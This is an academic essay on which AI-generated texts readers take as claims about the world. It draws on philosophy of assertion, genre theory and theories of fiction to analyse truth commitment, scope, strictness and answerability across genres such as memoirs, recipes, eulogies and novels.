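# Which AI-Generated Texts Are Read as Claims About the World

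## Assertion, genre and text that imitates

Large language models produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. People use them, mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write news summaries, legal briefs, wedding speeches and ghost stories. Readers expect a news summary to be true but not a ghost story. They learned such expectations from human writers, since reporters usually checked their facts and novelists usually made up their stories. A model can produce text in either form, whether or not anyone has checked the facts. The philosophy of language and the study of genre are therefore as relevant as computer science to deciding which generated texts readers may take as claims about the world, and who is responsible for those claims.

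Suppose a program writes the sentence "The bridge collapsed in 1987, killing eleven people." Someone who has asked a chatbot about a bridge in their town may take this to mean that the bridge collapsed that year and that eleven people died. Readers of a news report would take it the same way, and would also expect that a reporter had checked the death toll and that the paper would correct any error. Readers of a novel imagine the collapse and would not normally expect the death toll to be accurate. In a debate speech, the other side can demand evidence for the sentence. In a role-play where a user has asked the program to speak as a retired engineer, the sentence describes the engineer's invented past. In a list of story ideas, it is a premise for a possible story.

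The sentence has the same words and literal meaning in all six places. Readers may hold it to a different standard in each place, and nothing in the sentence itself determines which standard applies.

### Content and force

Philosophers of language separate a sentence's content, roughly the state of affairs it describes, from its force, which is what someone does by uttering it, such as stating, asking, guessing or ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* credits the distinction to the German logician Gottlob Frege and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. For example, a person who says "If the bridge collapsed in 1987, the county will have a record" utters the words "the bridge collapsed in 1987" without stating that it did. Peirce remarked that people can affirm, deny, doubt or wish the same proposition, and that it "does not thereby become a different proposition".

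The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* borrows a comparison from the philosopher Stenius between content and a chemical radical, a group of atoms that normally cannot exist by itself. Content is likewise inert until someone puts it forward with some force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share a content, but speakers use them to ask, order and assert. Being true does not give a content force either. If a technician in a windowless room tests a microphone by saying "It's raining", and it happens to be raining outside, the technician has said something true without asserting anything.

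The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no word or sign could fix a sentence's force in every context, because liars, jokers and actors would use it too. Some philosophers dispute the argument, but it fits the bridge case. A novelist can write "I swear to you that the bridge collapsed", and the sentence is still a line in a novel.

### What assertion asks of a speaker

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. Peirce compared it to signing a contract, with social or moral penalties if the claim turns out to be false. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides this answerability into two parts that earlier writers often conflated. Accountability means being open to blame, or at least to a damaged reputation, if the claim is false. Discursive responsibility is the duty to answer fair challenges, such as "Is that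 true?", by giving reasons, referring the challenger to whoever one relied on, or else retracting the claim.

These duties distinguish asserting from guessing. Someone who says flatly that Luca kissed Mara can't dismiss the question "How do you know?", but someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can, because a guesser hasn't claimed to know.

Debating is harder to classify. A competitive debater must argue for a thesis that everyone understands to be a pose, and on Marsili's account it would be inappropriate to blame the debater because the thesis is false. That seems right for the thesis but much less right for a factual claim used to support it, such as an account of a bridge disaster. Debaters usually present dates and death tolls as evidence, so an opponent who found out that the speaker had invented the disaster would have good reason to complain.

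The philosopher John MacFarlane has proposed that speakers must retract an assertion that turns out not to be true. Ordinary people seem more lenient. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, reviewed the experiments and found no general requirement to retract statements that are false in the context in which someone assesses them. A safer rule is that a speaker who faces a fair challenge must defend the claim or withdraw it.

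Blame is also less automatic than Peirce's contract suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by John Turri about Maria, a watch collector who wrongly believes that she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. Most participants answered that she should not tell a guest that she has it. Reuter and Brössel then pointed out that Maria knew her inventory contained occasional mistakes, and that Turri had asked what she *should* say when the better question was whether she was permitted to say it. When they changed both things, most participants answered that she was permitted to say it. Kneer likewise found that people accept a false claim from a speaker with good grounds but do not consider a hunch sufficient. The encyclopedia concludes that the matter needs more research. If the later results hold, listeners care most about whether the speaker had grounds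 for the claim, which is often in doubt with generated text.

All these marks belong to a speaker, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can be one. Readers of an accident report must decide whether to trust it before that dispute is settled, so a term based on readers' expectations is useful. A text's *truth commitment* is the reasonable expectation it creates in readers that certain of its statements are true and that someone is responsible for them. This expectation is reasonable in someone who trusts an ordinary-looking accident report that no reporter wrote, but not in someone who mistakes a thriller for the day's news.

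A text can have a truth commitment in this sense whether or not the program that produced it asserted anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an obsolete label on a bottle, which in a weak sense still presents something as true even though nobody now applies it to the contents. Such a label can still mislead someone who pours from the bottle. It also matters little whether readers can find whoever is answerable for a text. Marsili points out that readers of anonymous message board posts may be unable to identify whoever made a false claim, but they keep the right to blame that person.

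### Speech genres

Readers judge a sentence's force by the kind of text it appears in, because the wording alone does not determine that force. The classic account of these kinds is the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's essay "The Problem of Speech Genres", translated in Bakhtin (1986), *Speech Genres and Other Late Essays*. Bakhtin observes that every sphere of human activity develops its own "relatively stable types" of utterance, each with typical subject matter, style and construction. They include one-word replies, military commands, business documents, scientific papers and multivolume novels. He adds that people command a large repertoire of genres without knowing it, like Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who did not know he was speaking prose.

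According to Bakhtin, listeners use this repertoire to guess an utterance's genre from its very first words, and from then on they anticipate its rough length, its structure and its ending. He offers this as an observation and reports no experiment, but it will be familiar to anyone who has heard a joke begin with "A man walks into a bar".

Bakhtin also discusses a sentence similar to the bridge sentence, "The sun has risen", which by itself "belongs to nobody". It can lead up to "It's time to get up" or to "Let's get some more sleep", and the listener responds differently in each case. A novelist can use it to describe a landscape. It becomes a real assertion, with which somebody might agree or disagree, only in certain settings, such as when it answers the question of whether the sun has risen.

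One genre can also contain another. A letter in a novel looks like a letter, with a date and greeting, but it has its everyday significance only within the story and relates to the real world only through the novel as a whole. Printed without the rest of the novel, it would look like any other letter, so a reader who recognises the form of a passage may still have to ask what the passage is part of.

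Bakhtin describes expectations about a genre's length and construction but says little about reliability. Readers also expect different degrees of reliability from a news report and a ghost story, so for the purpose of judging generated text, a *genre* is a recognisable type of text or utterance with shared expectations about its form, its purpose and its relation to fact. Bakhtin's theory is also hard to apply to generated text because he held that speech can exist only as the utterances of particular speaking people. He was writing decades before programs could produce a speech on request.

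### How models pick up genres

Nobody has to give a language model a list of genres. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces the method behind these models to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 described the complexity of a message by how easily one can predict its next letter or word. Early programs counted how often, for example, "Ishmael" follows "Call me" in a collection of texts, and turned the counts into probabilities. Today's models instead use neural networks, which can draw on very long stretches of preceding text and handle word sequences that never occurred in the collection.

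The first and longest phase of this learning is pre-training. Developers give the model the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next. A paragraph that opens with a town's name and a date is likely to continue differently from one that opens with "Once upon a time". A model that predicts both well has in effect learned to recognize the two genres from their first words, much as Bakhtin's listener does.

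In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, compared three prompts. Asked to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will supply "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, it will supply "the Shire", and it will complete "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a human user, the first is a fact about the physical world, the second a fact about an imaginary one, and the third some words from a nursery rhyme. The model performs the same task each time, producing likely words, and Shanahan concluded that the distinctions are invisible at that level.

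This describes the task more reliably than it describes everything a model learns by practising it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that accurate prediction requires factual knowledge, and that continuing a story requires some model of its characters and implied author. A system that has learned these things may well distinguish Frodo from Armstrong, but the task still gives a likely continuation no extra credit for being true.

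Developers have a practical reason to train on many genres. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared models that were each trained on one register, a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as news or discussion. The model trained only on news was among the worst, while the one trained on opinion pieces surprisingly ranked fourth. No single register produced a better model than the full mixture, although texts that combine instruction with information did. These rankings depend on the chosen benchmarks, which measured general ability, not reliability.

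Roland and So isolated the effect of training on novels. They used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, whereas chatbots predict the next word. They trained two versions on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia version predicted 65% of the hidden words correctly and the mixed version 63%. On unseen novels, the figures were 54% and 66%. Even on Wikipedia articles, the mixed version did better on some words, mainly pronouns such as "she" and "them" and also "could" and "would", but it did worse on first names such as "michelle".

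Roland and So then had the models compose sentences by hiding and refilling random words hundreds of times. The Wikipedia version produced sentences about a nest with between twenty-eight and thirty-one eggs and a single that reached number 22 on the American charts. With novels in the mixture, about half of the sampled sentences contained dialogue and another quarter narrated what characters did or thought. Novels made up only a quarter of the training text, yet about three quarters of the output resembled them. The sample was only fifty sentences, and BERT is an old model that wasn't designed for writing. Roland and So also argue that the voice of present-day chatbots comes partly from fictional characters, an attractive idea that an experiment on BERT can't establish.

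That voice develops after pre-training, which leaves a model that will continue whatever text it receives. Developers lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. In post-training they adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think of the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The default genre is therefore a well-informed person's answer to a question, and the model writes the bridge sentence in that tone unless the user asks for another, such as a novelist's or a reporter's.

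Generated text of this kind is *mimetic output*, which reproduces the form of a genre with or without its usual *backing*. The backing is the observation, research, source or experience that a text of the genre normally rests on. Another sentence from the Wikipedia version of BERT has the form of an encyclopedia without the backing. It gives two exact dates in October and November 1902 for parliamentary elections in British India and includes the local name, "lok sabha", in brackets. But the Lok Sabha is the lower house of independent India's parliament and first sat in 1952.

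Mimetic output can be true. A model's training data may include many newspaper articles that give the real date of a bridge collapse, and an assistant with web access may look up the accident report before answering. But a model can also produce the same sentence just by following the conventions of accident reporting, which include giving a specific year and death toll.

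## What a genre commits a text to

Readers are entitled to expect different things of different factual texts. Suppose the sentence about the bridge appears in a memoir by a woman who grew up beside the river, but the bridge actually collapsed in 1986. Most readers would forgive her mistake. They would be less forgiving if it appeared in a coroner's report, and they would feel cheated by the memoir if no bridge had ever stood there. A genre's truth commitment has three parts, each of which can vary independently.

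*Scope* is the statements that the genre presents as true. The memoir's scope includes the bridge, the family and the main events, but probably not the exact words of a conversation from forty years ago. *Strictness* is how much error, rounding or embellishment readers allow within that scope. They allow a coroner almost no error in the number of dead. *Answerability* concerns who must correct a wrong statement, such as the memoirist or the coroner's office.

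A tide table covers less than a family's Christmas letter but is held to a much stricter standard, so it makes little sense to ask which is "more factual". The table contains little besides times and heights, but sailors need these to be accurate, and a public office is usually responsible for them. The letter covers a whole year of births, illnesses and holidays, and nobody checks it for accuracy.

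### Genre as social action

The rhetoric scholar Carolyn Miller gave an account of genre in 1984 that helps explain where such expectations come from. She defined a genre by what people use it to do, not by its form or content. *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)* describes it as a typified response to a recurring situation and as a "macro" speech act. A whole document can recommend someone for a job, just as one sentence can promise or warn. A genre connects the writer's private purpose with a need that other people recognise, which Miller calls an exigence. A letter of recommendation, for example, serves both a teacher who wants to help a former student and an employer who has to choose among strangers.

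If that is right, how people use a genre should tell us a good deal about what it commits a text to. The employer can't use the letter unless the student took the teacher's course. A family that receives a ransom note needs to know whether the sender has the hostage, but hardly cares whether the note describes the gang's grievances accurately.

Miller developed her theory by studying documents that didn't work. A 1969 law required US agencies to write an Environmental Impact Statement for every major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies had produced about 10,000 of them by 1975, and by the end of 1977 they faced 938 lawsuits under the law. The statements shared a name, a legal purpose and much of their form, but Miller concluded that the early ones were not a genre, because readers could not interpret them as one coherent action. Part of the trouble was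 that environmental scientists dealt in probabilities while the format required objectivity and quantities, which looks like a conflict over strictness. The case also suggests that an official label and a standard layout can't create a settled commitment by themselves.

Miller presents her account as one possible way to classify texts. When Dryer (2015), in *The Fact That I Could Write About It Made Me Think It*, asked whether the "as" in "Genre as Social Action" could now become an "is", Miller was reluctant to make the change, because the most helpful description depends on the inquirer's purpose. Her account explains why people write recommendation letters better than it explains how inaccurate those letters are allowed to be.

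### The autobiographical pact

The French critic Philippe Lejeune wanted to know how readers tell an autobiography from a novel written as one. Charles University's *Le pacte autobiographique*, a set of course notes on his 1975 book, quotes him admitting that nothing inside the text separates them, since novelists can imitate every device autobiographers use to seem authentic. Lejeune told Penloup (2006), in *Cette nappe d’écriture souterraine…*, that if the difference lay in neither form nor content, it had to lie in the act. He worked out a small theory of such acts before discovering that philosophers already had one.

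Lejeune coined the term "autobiographical pact", which *Pacte autobiographique* (Lejeune, 2017) defines as an author's commitment to tell his or her own life without fiction or concealment. The usual sign of the pact is that the author on the cover, the narrator and the protagonist share a name, which identifies them as the same person. The French novelist Colette named the heroine of one series Claudine, so those books are not autobiography, however closely Claudine's life resembles Colette's. Jean-Paul Sartre never announces in *Les Mots* that he is writing an autobiography, but Lejeune counted it as one because the protagonist has Sartre's name.

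Lejeune treated this identity as all or nothing, but he held that resemblance to real life comes in degrees. A text's commitment can therefore have degrees even if whether its author has made it is a yes-or-no question. As the Charles University notes explain, autobiography shares with history and biography a "referential pact", which fixes the area of reality that a text is about (its scope) and how close a likeness its author claims (its strictness). Lejeune's account also includes answerability, because his author is a real person with social responsibilities as well as the producer of a text.

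An inaccurate autobiography is still an autobiography, so readers can complain about its inaccuracies. Lejeune thought that readers of an autobiography look from the start for errors and distortions, rather than for resemblances to the author's life, as they would in a novel.

Lejeune's critics attacked both the identity and the pact. *The Autobiographical Pact, Forty-Five Years Later* (Allamand, 2018) recounts that Paul de Man and others thought autobiographers could never reach a unified self, let alone start from one. Allamand replies that Lejeune meant identity in a logical sense and was asking how readers come to accept it, not whether the self is really one thing. Elizabeth Bruss objected that authors and readers who share no institution can't be parties to a contract. Lejeune conceded that he had overvalued the contract, spoke for a time of "commitment", and later defended "pact" as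 the name for an act the author performs. The revised version suits generated text better, since people who come across a memoir online have not agreed to anything. They have seen a real person's name, and Lejeune observed that such names "convey an aura of truth" to whatever is near them.

### The backing that people assume

Readers also have expectations about how a writer came to know things. *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure in assertion* (2026), an experimental study from the University of Haifa, found that the evidence listeners expect a speaker to have depends on the context. In some contexts listeners assumed direct evidence, such as having seen the thing, and in others indirect evidence, such as a report. They expected the speaker to disclose evidence that was less direct than the context suggested, with a phrase like "I hear that", but expected no comment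 when it was more direct.

If someone walks in from the street and says "It's raining", for example, people assume that this person saw or felt the rain. Someone who only checked a weather app in the lobby ought to mention the app. But when a colleague at a desk in a windowless office says it's raining, everyone assumes the colleague checked an app, and a colleague who happens to have just been outside needn't say so.

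When speakers add nothing about their evidence, listeners therefore assume it is the usual kind or better. The experiments concerned speakers and audiences, so applying them to written genres is an extrapolation, but it seems a fair one because readers infer the usual evidence partly from the genre. Readers of a hotel review, for example, assume that the reviewer stayed there. A reviewer who worked from the brochure would have to say so, and very few readers would think to ask.

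### From form to unsupported commitment

A generated hotel review brings these points together into an argument:

1. Readers identify a text's genre from its form and its setting.
2. They expect a text of that genre to have a certain backing unless something tells them otherwise.
3. A language model can reproduce the form without needing the backing.
4. So mimetic output can create a truth commitment that nothing supports.

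Bakhtin holds that listeners recognise a genre from its opening words, but Lejeune's discussion of novelists shows how misleading form can be. Often the setting determines how a text is classified, such as a name on a cover or a website that carries only reviews. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since generated text regularly appears in settings that people built for human writing. When the setting is uninformative, as in a forwarded message, readers have little except the text's form to go on. The argument requires that readers often classify texts by form and that it is usually reasonable for them to do so.

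The expectation of backing is less secure for some genres than for others. Readers of Miller's impact statements disagreed about what the documents were supposed to do, and a new kind of text may carry no settled expectation. The expectation seems strong for old and familiar genres, and human deceivers relied on it long before language models existed. *Misinformation As Genre Function* (2024) argues that the typicality and recurrence of genres create the opportunity for misinformation.

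Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it from a calibrated instrument, with logs and standards that would expose an error. A model that works from text alone can produce the same sentence because numbers of that sort fit the genre. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and could be true in either. But if the sample had contained 5 mg, the laboratory would probably have produced a different sentence, while the model would have produced the same one.

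Reynolds also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its particulars, so a model may write competently about a well-documented subject and still invent a quotation or a list of authors. A careful reader would use such details to check the rest of the text.

Some languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar, which allows a sharper test. Turkish speakers choose between two past-tense endings, *-DI*, which goes with firmer commitment, and *-mIş*, which suits events the speaker has only heard about or inferred. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) varied how trustworthy an outside source was. People used relatively more *-DI* when the source was trustworthy and relatively more *-mIş* when it was not. Language models did not reliably reproduce this pattern, and their choices shifted with the format of the prompt. They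 could produce the endings without keeping track of what the endings convey to a listener. The test predates the strongest current models, which may do better.

But many assistants no longer work from text alone. Reynolds counts document retrieval, measuring tools and running code as ways for facts to correct an output, and predicts that each will help only with tasks that need it. Retrieval can supply a clinical guideline but not today's reading of a patient's blood pressure. Reynolds proposes an experiment to test this prediction, so the sizes of these effects remain open. Users can also supply facts. Someone who has stayed at a hotel can type in what the room was like and have the model write it up. The argument requires only what these cases show, that texts that look exactly the same can differ in whether they have backing.

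### Readers who discount machines

Perhaps readers trust text less when a machine wrote it. If all readers did this with all generated text, it would not create the expectations that human text does, and it would mislead nobody.

This works only for readers who know that a model wrote the text, and experiments would have to show whether even they apply such a discount. People who give a generated accident report an 80% chance of being right still take its date and death toll as claims about a real accident. The discount would therefore lower their confidence without changing which parts of the text they read as claims about the world. A uniform discount would also lower trust in a date that the model had just looked up by as much as trust in one that it had made up.

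The objection could still become correct. A truth commitment depends on what readers may *reasonably* expect, and if it became common knowledge that generated hotel reviews are not based on a stay, readers could no longer reasonably expect one. The anthropologist Ilana Gershon doubts that anyone can foresee such norms. In *Bullshit Genres*, Gershon (2023) recalls studying how people used new media to end relationships in 2007 and 2008 and expecting shared rules for Facebook to emerge. Ten years later people agreed more, but about a wide range of media and not about Facebook in particular. She expected the norms around AI to stay unsettled for some time as well.

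### The chat window

A subtler objection is that the chat window, where most people meet generated text, may be a genre of its own that overrides the form of any text within it. Bakhtin pointed out that a letter inside a novel relates to the world only through the novel. A news story inside a chat may likewise relate to the world only through the chat. Ruyant (2025) supports a strong version of this view in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*. He argues that models mostly generate fictitious instances of appropriate writing, so conversing with a chatbot amounts to engaging in a fiction.

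Gershon's account of how people responded to ChatGPT suggests instead that no single genre overrides the rest. In her view, they treated it as a "genre machine" that reproduces and adjusts genres on request. They asked for wedding vows, court filings, screenplays and essays, and presumably wanted the vows to work as vows. Some used it as a search engine, which worked poorly in 2023. They had apparently brought expectations from an older medium.

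Miller faced a similar question about blogs. She and Dawn Shepherd first analysed the blog as a genre of self-disclosure, but later found many blogs about politics and civic life, whose writers had different aims. In a survey of 233 bloggers, 37% wrote mainly about their own lives and 11% about politics and government. Miller and Shepherd concluded that the blog was a medium that could support several genres, and the chat window looks like another.

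The window does still affect how people read. A user who has just asked for a ghost story knows from the request what the reply is, as a reader knows from a book's cover. But if the window really were a genre, its default would presumably be the one that developers train for, a well-informed assistant's answer to a question, which has a considerable truth commitment of its own. The override would then replace one commitment with another. Ruyant's fiction lasts only until someone uses the text. He allows that these fictions can become performative when people appropriate them, as a couple do when they read generated vows aloud at their wedding.

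Whether a model's words refer to the world makes little difference here, because a reader who projects a meaning onto "Bake at 180°C" will still set the oven to 180. Gershon holds that no machine utterance refers to the world and that any reference is the reader's projection. Philosophers disagree about this, and Reynolds is willing to grant that a model's words can refer.

### Four hard cases

Recipes, horoscopes, eulogies and advertisements are hard to classify as either fact or fiction. Keeping the three parts separate makes these genres easier to describe. The entries below are judgements about ordinary practice, and readers in other places may judge some of them differently.

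| Genre | Scope | Strictness | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Quantities, times and temperatures; that the steps produce an edible dish | Loose on seasoning, tight on food safety | The recipe's writer or publisher |
| Horoscope | Positions of the planets; for believers, the forecast too | Exact on the planets, very loose on the forecast | The astrologer, chiefly to believers |
| Eulogy | The facts of the life and the events in the anecdotes | Generous on praise and omissions, less so on invention | The speaker |
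| Advertisement | Price, contents and measurable claims | Tight within that scope; vague superlatives fall outside it | The advertiser, often by law |

A recipe consists mostly of commands, which are neither true nor false, but cooks take it to imply that somebody has made the dish and that it came out well. The scope of a text's claims can therefore include one that is never written down. A model is least likely to have any backing for this implied claim. It may retrieve a tested recipe, but if it then swaps the flour for ground almonds and halves the baking time, nobody has tried the result.

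Horoscopes are hard to classify because their readers expect different things. Many people read them for amusement and would never demand a correction when a prediction fails. A client who pays an astrologer expects at least a properly calculated chart. The same paragraph can therefore make more claims about the world in a consultation than on a newspaper's puzzle page. A generated horoscope does a casual reader almost no harm, unless it gets wrong an astronomical fact the reader cares about, such as which constellation Mars is in.

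Mourners expect a eulogy to be partial, so no one asks for evidence that the dead man was the kindest person in Leeds or objects if the speaker leaves out the man's first marriage. But if the speaker describes a fishing trip on which the man taught his daughter to swim, the family will assume that the trip took place. The name matters here much as it does for Lejeune, because it ties every anecdote to one real person. A model given only the name and dates can easily invent a fishing trip, since eulogies so often include something of the kind. If the daughter has typed in her own memories, she is backing the anecdotes drawn from them.

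Buyers don't take "the best coffee in the world" in an advertisement as a factual claim, but they do rely on "500 g" and "decaffeinated". Advertisements mix both kinds of statement in the same tone, and a model asked to make an advertisement more persuasive may add either. For a used bicycle, it might add "a dream to ride", which is harmless, or "new brake pads", which is common in such advertisements but may be false of this bicycle. The seller is responsible for the claim about the brake pads, and so has to notice it before the advertisement is published.

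## What fiction suspends and what it leaves standing

Fiction frees its author from answering for most statements, but not all. A novelist can invent a used bicycle's new brake pads, or its rider's drowning, and nobody has grounds for complaint, as a buyer would if the bicycle's seller had invented the brake pads. But if the rider cycled from Paddington to Waterloo without crossing the Thames, readers who know London would say that the novelist had made a mistake.

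Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction*, define a fiction as a partly false story told with the intention that the audience recognise it as such. They use the teller's state of mind to separate fiction from mistakes, lies and religious myths. Suppose a villager tells a visitor that a drowned bride walks across the old bridge at night. The story is a mistake if the villager wrongly believes it, and a lie if the villager invented the bride to keep trespassers away. It is closer to a myth if the villager expects everyone to accept the bride whether or not she is real. It is fiction if the villager tells it by the fire to give a willing visitor a fright.

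Under this definition, a text can be fiction even if everything in it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes a historical novelist whose inventions happen to match exactly what took place. The book would still be a novel, because the novelist never offered the invented parts as true. Readers usually learn this from a *fictional frame*, which is any sign that they should imagine the statements rather than believe them. The frame can be the word "novel" on a cover or the reader's own request for a ghost story.

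### Why novelists are not liars

The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, asked how Iris Murdoch could open a novel with a second lieutenant pottering in a Dublin garden in April 1916 without claiming that any such officer existed. Her words have their ordinary meanings, and a reporter who wrote them in a newspaper would be committed to their truth, to having evidence for them and to believing them. Searle answered that Murdoch only pretends to make assertions, without deceiving anyone, like someone who pretends to be Richard Nixon in a game of charades rather than to get past the Secret Service.

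According to Searle, conventions make this pretence possible by suspending the rules that normally connect words with the world. A liar needs no such conventions, because he simply breaks the rules while they are in force.

But as the philosopher Gregory Currie objected in 1990, people also pretend to assert things when they mimic a pompous colleague or speak ironically, and neither is writing fiction. In *Standing in the last ditch* (2014), Currie suggested that Searle could add a requirement that the pretence aim to get an audience to imagine what the speaker pretends to assert. This excludes the mimic, but it makes the audience's imagining as important as the author's pretence.

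Kendall Walton had already based a theory of fiction on that imagining. If children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears, a child who comes across a stump must imagine a bear. Walton called such objects props and held that novels are props too. On his view, a text is fiction if its function is to make readers imagine what it describes. The author's intentions can help give a text this function but are not essential, so the theory appeals to people who regard a chatbot's output as make-believe.

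Walton's category is wide enough to include vivid histories, such as Prescott's account of the conquest of Peru, and Norman Mailer's *The Executioner's Song*, about the execution of the murderer Gary Gilmore. Critics objected that an exciting history is still a history. Walton replied that the everyday distinction between fiction and non-fiction is a rough one and that he meant to replace it. This is consistent, but readers who want to know whether Utah really executed Gilmore still need the everyday distinction, because a text can ask them both to imagine an event and to believe it happened.

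Currie makes the author's intention essential again. On his account, a fiction-maker intends the audience to imagine something and to recognise that intention. People could use the Bible, *Middlemarch* or word-like erosion marks on a rock as a guide to imagining, but only *Middlemarch* is fiction, because only its maker meant it for that use. In 1990 Currie added that a work of fiction can be true only by accident, which excludes vivid but accurate histories.

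The philosopher Stacie Friend, in *Fiction as a Genre*, offers counterexamples from both fiction and history. Elizabeth Gaskell's novel *Mary Barton* opens with an accurate description of a public footpath through fields near Manchester, which Gaskell meant her readers to believe. In his histories, the Roman writer Tacitus made up speeches and battle scenes that his readers were not supposed to believe.

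Currie replies that the basic unit of fiction is the single utterance, not the whole work. Gaskell can therefore assert that the footpath exists while inventing the Bartons. About whole works, Currie claims only that two written with exactly the same communicative intentions must have the same status, as fiction, non-fiction or some mixture. Friend thinks this misses what people argue about. When Edmund Morris put a fictional narrator into his authorised biography of Ronald Reagan, critics already knew which parts he had made up. They objected because the book was published as non-fiction. Currie concedes that his remaining claim about whole works is weak, and that any theory of this kind has poor prospects if some further problems are serious.

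Friend proposes that fiction and non-fiction are two very broad genres. Standard features count towards a work's membership in a genre, contra-standard features count against it, and variable features, such as the number of chapters, make no difference. Made-up material is standard for fiction and contra-standard for non-fiction, but one contra-standard feature is not enough to exclude a work. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* used a novelist's techniques to report a real murder case and remained non-fiction. A feature's classification can also change over time, since invented speeches were standard in Roman history but would now disgrace a historian.

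Some philosophers find this weighing of features too subjective to support an important distinction. Friend answers that the distinction matters because it affects how readers respond. James Frey published *A Million Little Pieces* as a memoir of drug abuse, and readers were outraged to discover that he had fabricated much of it. Had he published it as a novel, no one would have minded. This explains why the classification matters, but it gives little help in classifying a work that has features of both fiction and nonfiction.

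Friend's and Currie's accounts are most useful together for judging generated text. Readers need to know what sort of work they are reading, and Friend's account explains how they decide. Even when they know it is a novel, they may still wonder whether there is a footpath near Manchester, and to settle that they have to consider the single statement, as Currie does.

### What is true in a story

In the Sherlock Holmes stories, it is true that Holmes is a detective and false that he is a short-order cook, although no such man existed. Much that Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote down is also true in them. In *Truth in fiction*, David Lewis (1978) proposed a way to work out what else is true, using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. He compares the worlds where a narrator tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if some such world where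 it holds differs less from our world than any such world where it does not.

In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by way of a bell rope. Conan Doyle made this up, so nobody in our world tells it as known fact. What is true in the story depends on worlds in which a real Dr Watson truthfully reports a case he witnessed. In some of these worlds Holmes has a liver, and in others he somehow lives without one. The worlds where he has a liver are more like ours, so it is true in the story that he has one. Worlds where his liver is of average size may be no more like ours than worlds where it isn't, so the story leaves the size open.

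The snake is a harder case. Conan Doyle called it a swamp adder, and many readers think he had a Russell's viper in mind. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes Carl Gans, who pointed out in *Scientific American* in 1970 that this viper is not a constrictor and so could not have climbed the rope. Watson could be reporting the case in either of two sorts of world. In one, vipers can climb ropes and Holmes is right. In the other, vipers are as they are here, the snake got in some other way, and Holmes is wrong. The second seems closer to our world, so Lewis's formula makes it true in the story that Holmes bungled the case, which hardly any reader would accept.

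For such cases, Lewis had a second version that measures closeness from the worlds that fit the openly shared beliefs of the author's community, rather than from the actual world. Conan Doyle's public accepted the climbing snake, perhaps because they trusted him, so on this version Holmes is right. But it gives wrong results for other works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it implies that God exists in a Victorian novel that never mentions religion, and that women are markedly inferior to men in many other works.

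Both versions also have trouble with contradictions. One story puts Watson's war wound in his shoulder and another puts it in his leg, and no possible world contains a single wound in both. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) preferred to divide such a fiction into consistent fragments and count as true whatever is true in any of them. It is then true that Watson had a shoulder wound and true that he had a leg wound, but not true that he had both.

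In *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, García-Carpintero adds the example of a very short story by Julio Cortázar, in which a man reads a novel whose events turn out to be happening around him and lead to his murder. No one could tell this story as known fact in any world much like ours. García-Carpintero thinks Lewis's approach can handle such cases if we drop the idea that storytelling is merely pretended reporting.

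Friend's *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* proposes a simpler rule, that whatever is true in reality is also true in a story unless the work excludes it. She cites an experiment in which Weisberg and Goodstein gave people three stories and asked whether facts that the stories didn't mention were true in them. For the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the less realistic ones, they accepted mathematical facts at the same rate but only around half of the scientific ones. Friend accepts the odd consequence that the Higgs boson exists in Voltaire's *Candide*, which is harmless because nobody asks about it.

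Something can be true in a story without its author being committed to its truth in the real world. Voltaire did not claim that the Higgs boson exists, even if it exists in the world of his fiction. In Conan Doyle's story a snake climbs a rope, but Gans could still object that real vipers do not. Lewis and Friend explain what readers should imagine, but readers need a different test for what to believe.

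### What still counts as a mistake

Searle wrote that the test for what an author is committed to "is what counts as a mistake". This test gives different results for invented particulars, background facts about the real world, general claims about people, and statements about named living people.

Invented characters, dialogue and events normally fall outside a novel's scope of commitment, so Murdoch has made no mistake if no Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White ever pottered in a Dublin garden. These details can still contradict one another, as Watson's wounds do, but that is a flaw in the story, not a false claim about the world.

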